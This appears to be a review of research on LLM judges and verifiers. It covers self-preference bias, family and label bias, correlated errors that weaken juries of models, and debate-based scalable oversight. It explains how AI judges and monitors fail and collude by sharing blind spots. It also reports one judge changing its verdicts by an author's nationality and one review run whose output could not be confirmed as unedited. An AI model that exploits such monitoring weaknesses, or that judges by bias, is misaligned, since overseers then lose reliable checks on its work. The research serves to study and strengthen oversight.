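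Both results are possible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge's answer is right in 96 out of 100 such pairs, and the judge always picks its own answer. Then 96% of its self-preferences are legitimate, but it misses all four of its own errors. The share of legitimate preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can catch its own mistakes.

### Comparing equally wrong answers

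Even a judge that chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time may not be favouring itself. A model that got a question wrong may not know enough to judge other answers to it, and may find anyone's wrong answer convincing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than another model's answer.
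2. Record the probability that the judge prefers its own answer to the better one.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also wrong or worse, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The difference shows how much more the judge favours a bad answer when that answer is its own. The table gives some of the results. The fourth column is calculated from the two percentages the study reports.

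| Judge | Task (number of questions) | Prefers its own bad answer | Prefers another model's bad answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (20) | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (129) | 33% | 38% | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge (58) | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Knowledge (210) | 19% | 31% | −13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests (324) | 44% | 21% | +23 |
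| GPT-4 | News summaries, XSUM (104) | 47% | 70% | −23 |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no self-preference or the reverse. But individual judges differed widely from the average. On mathematics, the average reduction was 99%, yet Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points. Several other judges favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%.

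Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference, although they made few errors to test. The control also changed which judges looked most biased. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5 72B went from the third-lowest score to the highest. A developer who relied on the uncorrected scores might try to fix the wrong model.

The news summaries come from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, and the original finding reversed under the control. This reversal is weaker evidence than the mathematics results, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. When GPT-5 judged another model's summary worse, GPT-4 still preferred it about 70% of the time, so the two judges often disagreed about quality, and this disagreement may explain some of the reversal.

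Another concern is that one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only substitutes from models of similar ability. Both checks gave consistent results, with more uncertainty. Some substitutes may also have come from smaller or larger versions of the judge. In those cases, the control would also remove any preference for the model family's style, and might understate how much a judge favours familiar text.

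The control also casts doubt on reasoning as a remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict, and least often if they were trained to reason at length. When Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary models to reason step by step and applied their control, the results were mixed. Self-preference rose in some Qwen models and on the knowledge questions. Reasoning may help mainly by making judges better at hard questions, whoever wrote the answers.

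### Explaining what remains

Familiarity could account for part of the remaining preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge scored its own text, so the study measured whether judges favour text from other models in their family.

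Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and comparing the judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, and the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, and the others gave them 42.1%. In both cases, support was 7.6 points higher when the judge came from the same family. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers would confuse bias with answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers in the study and Yi the worst, so by that measure Qwen looks strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi looks unbiased.

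These gains may be underestimates. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties, which hides any family preference in them.

Text from a judge's own model family was much easier for the judge to predict, with an average log-probability per token equivalent to a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Adding this difference in predictability to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length reduced the family effect by 61%. That partly supports Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, but predictable text might also be better in ways that the other measures missed. A stronger test would change how predictable a text is without changing its quality.

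*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having models choose from ready-made sentences. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, which covered events, characters, settings and style. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the model from a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without being told which model had made it.

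Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also scored them highly. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 gave almost everything the same scores, so the researchers analysed the results with and without them. The other eight judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points after controls for selection quality and judge strictness.

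Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But that explanation is about text that a model finds easy to predict, and a shuffled list of sentences that someone else wrote may not be easier to predict just because the model would have picked the same ones. Although the average effect was near zero, it varied widely between judges when the researchers allowed it to differ, with a standard deviation of about half a point.

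### Author labels

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one another model's. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as another language model's work. The judge scored selections 0.43 points higher on average when they were labelled as its own, whichever model had made them, and the true author made no significant difference.

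The judges responded differently to the labels. The table shows how much each label changed the average score, compared with no label.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

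Claude and DeepSeek gave higher scores to work labelled as their own without marking down the rest, while GPT-5.5 marked down work labelled as another model's but didn't raise scores for work labelled as its own. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality by about 0.2 points out of 10, but lowered scores for feasibility by about 0.1.

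These labels did not name a model. Real names also introduce the models' reputations, which can outweigh any preference a model has for itself. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. The three models then chose the best post for each title with no names, true names, and names swapped in two ways.

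The name "Claude" generally made a post more likely to be chosen, and the name "Gemini" made it less likely. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names, 11% under its own name and 51% under Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% under its own name, 54% under ChatGPT's and 18% under Gemini's.

Saraf and colleagues write that, in one of the false-label conditions, the judges consistently favoured text they believed to be their own, but the paper's figures contradict this. In both of the examples they give, the judge favoured its own text under a rival's name. Gemini favoured its posts when they were labelled as Claude's, and Claude favoured its posts when they were labelled as ChatGPT's. With only 30 posts, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but Gemini rated posts under its own name poorly, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference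 for text that a judge believes is its own.

A judge can also rate a text that expresses a view lower when a label names the judge as its author. In Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which gave 192,000 ratings in total. One condition gave no author, and the others named one of the four models, an unspecified language model, an unspecified person, or a person from France, China or the United States.

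When no author was named, the models' rates of agreement with the statements were mostly above 90%. Three of the four models agreed less when they believed they had written a statement, even if another model had written it. The fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly more. The result for the other three is the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found for most judges. The difference may come from the task, since agreeing with an opinion differs from rating the quality of a piece of work.

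Nationality had a larger effect. All four models agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, whose agreement fell by about 6 points overall and by 24 points on politics and international relations. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed about 1 point more when the supposed author was Chinese.

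If labels matter most when the text leaves room for opinion, they should matter less for answers that a judge can check. Pardasani and Singh (2026) tested this in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* with 29 factual or reasoning questions and 29 political or preference questions. Seven judges scored answers by DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT OSS 120B and Sarvam M, first without the name of the model that wrote each answer and then with it. No judge scored its own answers, so the study tested the effect of reputation, not self-preference.

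The names made a negligible difference on factual questions and a larger one on contested questions. The largest reported effect was on questions about the geopolitics of computer chips, where the judge GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M 7 points higher when the name was shown. But this was a small pilot that tested 18 combinations of judge and author in each half of the question set, so about one per half should look significant by chance. One did among the factual questions and two did among the contested ones, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests. The pattern is plausible given the other experiments, but this one adds little evidence for it.

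### Hiding the author from the judge

Removing names from the prompt takes almost no effort and prevents judges from relying on them, but outsiders have to trust that the evaluator did it. Pardasani and Singh propose that the judge record a coded version of its score on a blockchain before learning who wrote the answer. Anyone could then confirm that the score didn't change after the judge learned this. The record alone can't prove that the judge didn't already know the author, and, as Pardasani and Singh point out, a judge might guess the author from the style.

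Hiding names also doesn't stop judges from favouring text that is familiar to them. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge that finds a text unusually easy to predict, but they did not test this. Awuni and colleagues recommend a panel in which no family of models dominates. In their experiment, replacing a balanced panel with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the results. The judges on a balanced panel may still share other biases. A verifier that checks a single solution may also accept wrong answers too readily when they come from models in its own family.

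The layout of a conversation can show who the author is even when the prompt names nobody. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

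## Checking one's own work, a relative's and a stranger's: 37 models as verifiers

A judge that prefers its own text is choosing between candidates, whereas a verifier usually sees a single solution, which may come from the same model, a related model or an unrelated one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared these three cases in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that verifiers helped most when the solution came from an unrelated model. The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions.

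The study covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most comparisons use the 21 post-trained models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The nine benchmarks include school and competition mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and generated puzzles such as Sudoku. The prompt described the verifier as a teacher marking a student's answer and instructed it to reason before giving a verdict. The prompt didn't name the model that had written the answer.

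### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues rate a verifier by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. Let s be the solver's accuracy, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

verifier gain = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·f) − s

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the verifier accepts 54 (90%) of the right answers. If it also accepts 12 (30%) of the 40 wrong answers, then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right. That is about 82%, a gain of about 22 points over the solver's 60%. If it accepts 28 (70%) of the wrong answers, then 54 of the 82 accepted answers are right, which is about 66%, a gain of about 6 points.

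| Solver's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 82% | 22 points |
| 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% | 6 points |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 96% | 6 points |

A verifier that accepts everything always has a gain of zero, even if most of its verdicts are right.

The formula is exact if the developer discards the rejected answers. Lu and colleagues instead have in mind a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In that case the formula tends to overstate the improvement, because some problems are much harder than others. If a solver always gets the same 60 of 100 problems right and the other 40 wrong, trying again can't help and only gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer.

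The researchers tested the formula by running this procedure with 144 pairs of solver and verifier, giving the solver up to ten attempts at each problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the relationship was closer with ten attempts than with three. The gain is therefore a reasonable way to compare verifiers, although it overestimates the size of the improvement.

### Strong models and their own mistakes

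Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers overall. But they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families, and slightly fewer from other families. As a result, they were more useful for checking other families' work but no more useful for checking their own.

For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two families of reasoning models, the gain from verification was largest when the solver and verifier came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and minimal when a model checked itself. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models benefited somewhat from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model finds little that the first one missed. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of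 Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the other two families.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing four model families that differ in many other ways. A model can also write "wait" without checking anything. A direct test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking itself while it solves a problem, then measure whether a separate check becomes more useful.

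Arithmetic also explains part of the pattern. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, which leaves little room for improvement. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker. In the last row of the table, a verifier whose error rates stay the same gains 22 points on a solver that is right 60% of the time, but only 6 points on one that is right 90% of the time.

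The same problem affects the post-training results. Post-training improved the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4% on average and reduced their gain from checking their own answers. We would expect this smaller gain even if the models had not become worse at checking.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why false acceptance also rose, but the difficulty of the errors might. Zhou and colleagues compared generators and found that strong solvers make errors that are harder to spot. A model that checks itself gets stronger as a solver and as a verifier together, so researchers have to give different verifiers the same wrong answers to separate the two effects.

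### The same wrong answers, six verifiers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for each verifier's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors are.

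All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A verifier that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would thus accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

This can happen even if a model doesn't recognise its own answer. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their original wrong answers, 79% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the originals. The model misreads the image in the same way both times, so it judges the wrong answer to be correct.

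Repeated checking didn't solve the problem. Each model revised its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 2% to 6% were corrected.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, it turns the difference into a neutral question about the image, such as which side of the body a finding is on. It then answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the original answer stands only if this new answer supports it. The check reduced false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that only re-solved the problem. It requires a neutral question that the model can answer from the image more reliably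 than the original question.

Lu and colleagues also found that some tasks are easier to check than others, with higher gains for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions about science or general knowledge. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but it usually needs to know a fact already in order to check it.

### Similar models, similar mistakes

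Lu and colleagues also asked whether a verifier is more lenient towards solutions that resemble its own. For 12 of the models, they used embeddings to measure how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and between model families. Between families, the verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

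A second measure of similarity was the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text. False acceptance again rose with similarity. The gain again fell between families but rose very slightly within them, although the paper describes the two sets of results as showing the same trend.

Model family is a rough guide to how similar two models are. The study counts DeepSeek and Qwen models as unrelated, although its four DeepSeek models are Qwen models retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. This probably makes the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

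Two models can also write in different styles and still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare the answers that models choose on multiple-choice questions. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

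similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they would happen to pick the same wrong option. Chance agreement is therefore about 65%. If the models actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also registers how confident the models are.)

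Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

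A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it has learned, so it will accept a wrong answer if it has learned the same error. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favor a familiar style. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking is not enough to prevent it, since other models may have learned the same errors.

The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

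None of this shows what causes the similarity. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Why shared errors weaken a jury

If one verifier misses an error, a second one might catch it. How often this happens depends on whether the two tend to miss the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If the verifiers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then both miss:

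p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each verifier misses 40% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.7, that adds 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6, and both miss about 33%. The second verifier then catches less than a fifth of what the first one missed, instead of the 60% it would catch if their misses were independent.

Correlations this high do occur when the same model votes several times. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues measured correlations between repeated votes on LLMBar of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. A single vote by Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the pairs, a majority of three on 47.5% and a majority of five on 48.2%. If the votes were independent, a majority of five would be right on only about 43%, because this judge is right less than half the time.

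The audit also shows that evaluators can predict a jury's accuracy if they know how correlated its votes are. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar, compared with 0.8 points for predictions that used the measured correlation.

Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, but still many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is:

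k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The table compares this jury with three from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). Those three juries judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs.

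| Jury | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine judges | 68% | 72% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models | 66% | 71% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 92% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models come from three companies, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The six frontier models in the last row are these three and three Gemini models. Among these six, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between the Gemini models (0.40), so using different companies' models made little difference. The mixed jury has the highest effective number because frontier and small open models shared few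 errors.

However, the mixed jury was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but weak judges can add independent evidence and still outvote better ones. On a second set of 300 pairs, which asked which response was safer, the frontier models were much less accurate than on the first set, and the mixed jury did best, with 71% against 68%.

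Kohli's jury of nine judges did hardly better than its best member, which scored 71.8%. On another dataset, the jury scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity isn't proof that they are right. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong at once. Some of the jury's errors are debatable, because the answer key is the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

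Low correlation between pairs of models doesn't guarantee that some model will catch every error. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on the same mathematics problems. On 5.2% of the problems, every model failed, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs predict. A vote can't pick the right answer if no model has given it, and a minority veto works only if at least a few verifiers notice the error.

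### Choosing a second verifier

These results seem to favour a second verifier from another family, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged the same claims, using a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

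This is because the formula's first term, p₁p₂, depends only on how often each verifier errs, and that term accounted for about half of the shared errors. If a verifier from another family is less accurate, its extra errors can therefore cancel out the benefit of its independence. The share of false claims that both verifiers accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so it is worth testing a particular pair instead of relying on the family names. This experiment used claims that neither model had written, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that models are lenient towards their own errors.

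Such a test usually needs labelled examples, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

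A second model can also help without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how improbable the answer was under a second model (*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*). Given one wrong and one right answer to multiple-choice knowledge questions, this signal picked out the wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of similar size and ability was enough on these questions. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal. The method takes little compute because the second model only reads the answer, but it will miss any error that is as probable under the second model as under the first.

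### A second review of the same document

All of these experiments use answers that are either right or wrong, but a document can contain several errors, and a reviewer may find only some of them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second review should come from a different model.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It planted five errors in each, 150 in all. The reviewers were Opus itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment had ten conditions and 900 review sessions. In the main comparison, Opus and GPT-5.4 reviewed the documents with the same prompt. Opus reviewed each document in a new session, without the conversation that had produced it.

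| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus and Opus | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4, on 29 documents | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4, on the same 29 documents | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The share of errors found rose a statistically significant 14 points when a GPT-5.4 review replaced the second Opus review. But the mixed pair beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by only 4.1 points, with an uncertainty interval of −2.1 to 10.3. The benefit may therefore come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model.

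The two models found partly different errors. Opus found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85, but would have found about 96 if their findings had been independent. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total by only two.

The best reviewer also depended on the type of document. Reviewers were compared by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. On code, Opus scored 40.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% when it also saw the original request. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Opus 24.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, had a lower overall F1 than Opus.

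Song audited the records before the final analysis and excluded two groups of sessions:

- **One run of 30 sessions in which Opus reviewed its work in the original conversation.** In this run, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output.
- **Fourteen failed calls to the other models.** Five timed out or crashed, and nine returned output that the program couldn't read. An earlier scoring had treated them as reviews that found nothing.

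The main comparison leaves out the excluded run, but the remaining Opus reviews have no raw output either, so nobody can check them in the same way. Their results also varied a lot, with three runs finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all runs, two Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7% of the errors, and the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7%. The published comparison uses the best result for each.

The scoring may also favour GPT-5.4. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English. Song did not check the matches by hand.

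Reviewers from other developers also raised a new kind of false alarm, which Song attributed to the reviewer's own training. A keyword search found 187 of these among their 1,995 false alarms (9.4%). In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature didn't exist, probably because it was too new or too specific to Opus's developer to appear in the reviewer's training data. Opus, which had written the documents, knew about these tools. Letting the reviewer look up current documentation might prevent many of these false alarms, but Song did not test this.

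## Debate before a weaker judge: when a critic corrects over-acceptance

In scalable oversight, a judge often has to rule on answers it could not have found itself. Researchers have mostly studied two set-ups. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before the judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In consultancy, one model argues unopposed for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy.

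When a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for it, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward the model had earned. Judges that see only one side's argument tend to accept too many answers. In the most detailed recent test, adding a critic corrected this in only three of five model pairs.

### Mixed results in 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The debaters and consultants could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after a consultancy. Human judges scored 88% and 78%. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

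Some of that benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge facts it lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and other subjects where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering without help.

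In both studies, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agreed would have scored 50%. A real assistant usually argues for the answer it believes. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant defended its own choice, the judges found it about as convincing when wrong as when right. When an opponent was present, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices but did slightly worse on the right ones.

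### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal went further and let the critic agree. Their debates have four steps:

1. A model, the proposer, answers a problem.
2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it is correct.
3. Both argue for their positions over two rounds.
4. A weaker model judges whether the answer is correct.

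In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer alone. The judge always sees the problem and the answer. The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched the correct grid.

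The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are justified. The F1 score for right answers does the same for acceptances, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. They chose it because consultancy pushes judges towards agreement, and a judge that accepts too much can still have high accuracy. If 74% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, since its F1 for wrong answers is zero. Macro-F1 depends on the error rate of the material, so it is safer to compare set-ups within a pair of models than between pairs.

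The table shows how the results changed from consultancy to debate. The error rates are calculated from the paper's counts and are approximate, because some consultancy runs covered slightly different answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% |
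| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs. A simpler judge prompt reduced the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The changes for the last two pairs were too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out gains much above 3 to 5 points.

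As a share of all verdicts, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs, while false rejections stayed roughly the same. The fall looks larger in the table because the table shows percentages of the wrong answers only, which made up about 26% to 40% of the total.

### What the critic adds

The researchers also showed the judge the answer with no arguments or with only the critic's first statement. The results for Opus 4.5 separate the effect of one-sided argument from the effect of criticism. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

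| What Opus 4.5 saw besides the puzzle | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 40% | 35% | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Answer and the proposer's arguments | 70% | 4% | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| Answer and one critique | 49% | 1% | 2.2 | +1.1 |
| Full debate | 47% | 1% | 2.3 | +1.1 |

The proposer's arguments helped the judge recognise right answers, but they also made it much slower to reject anything. Debate left the threshold almost as high and improved the judge's ability to tell right from wrong. (The d' values in the last two rows each depend on a single false rejection, so they are rough.)

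As a judge, Opus 4.5 accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after consultancy, but slightly more often than when it saw the answer alone. It could solve only 29% of these puzzles itself, and without help it rejected many correct answers, so the critic was useful mainly for confirming that an answer was right. The Qwen3.5-35B judge instead accepted too much. It accepted 64% of the wrong programs when it saw no arguments and 30% when it saw one critique, while its rate of false rejections changed little.

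### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. Their critics were better than the unaided judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their judges checked the critics' claims instead of repeating them.

The gpt-oss critic failed the first test because it agreed with 53% of the wrong answers, while the judge alone accepted only about 40%. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic's macro-F1 was only 0.7 points higher than the judge's. In the larger Qwen pair, the critic agreed with just 27% of the wrong answers, so the judge had much to gain from it.

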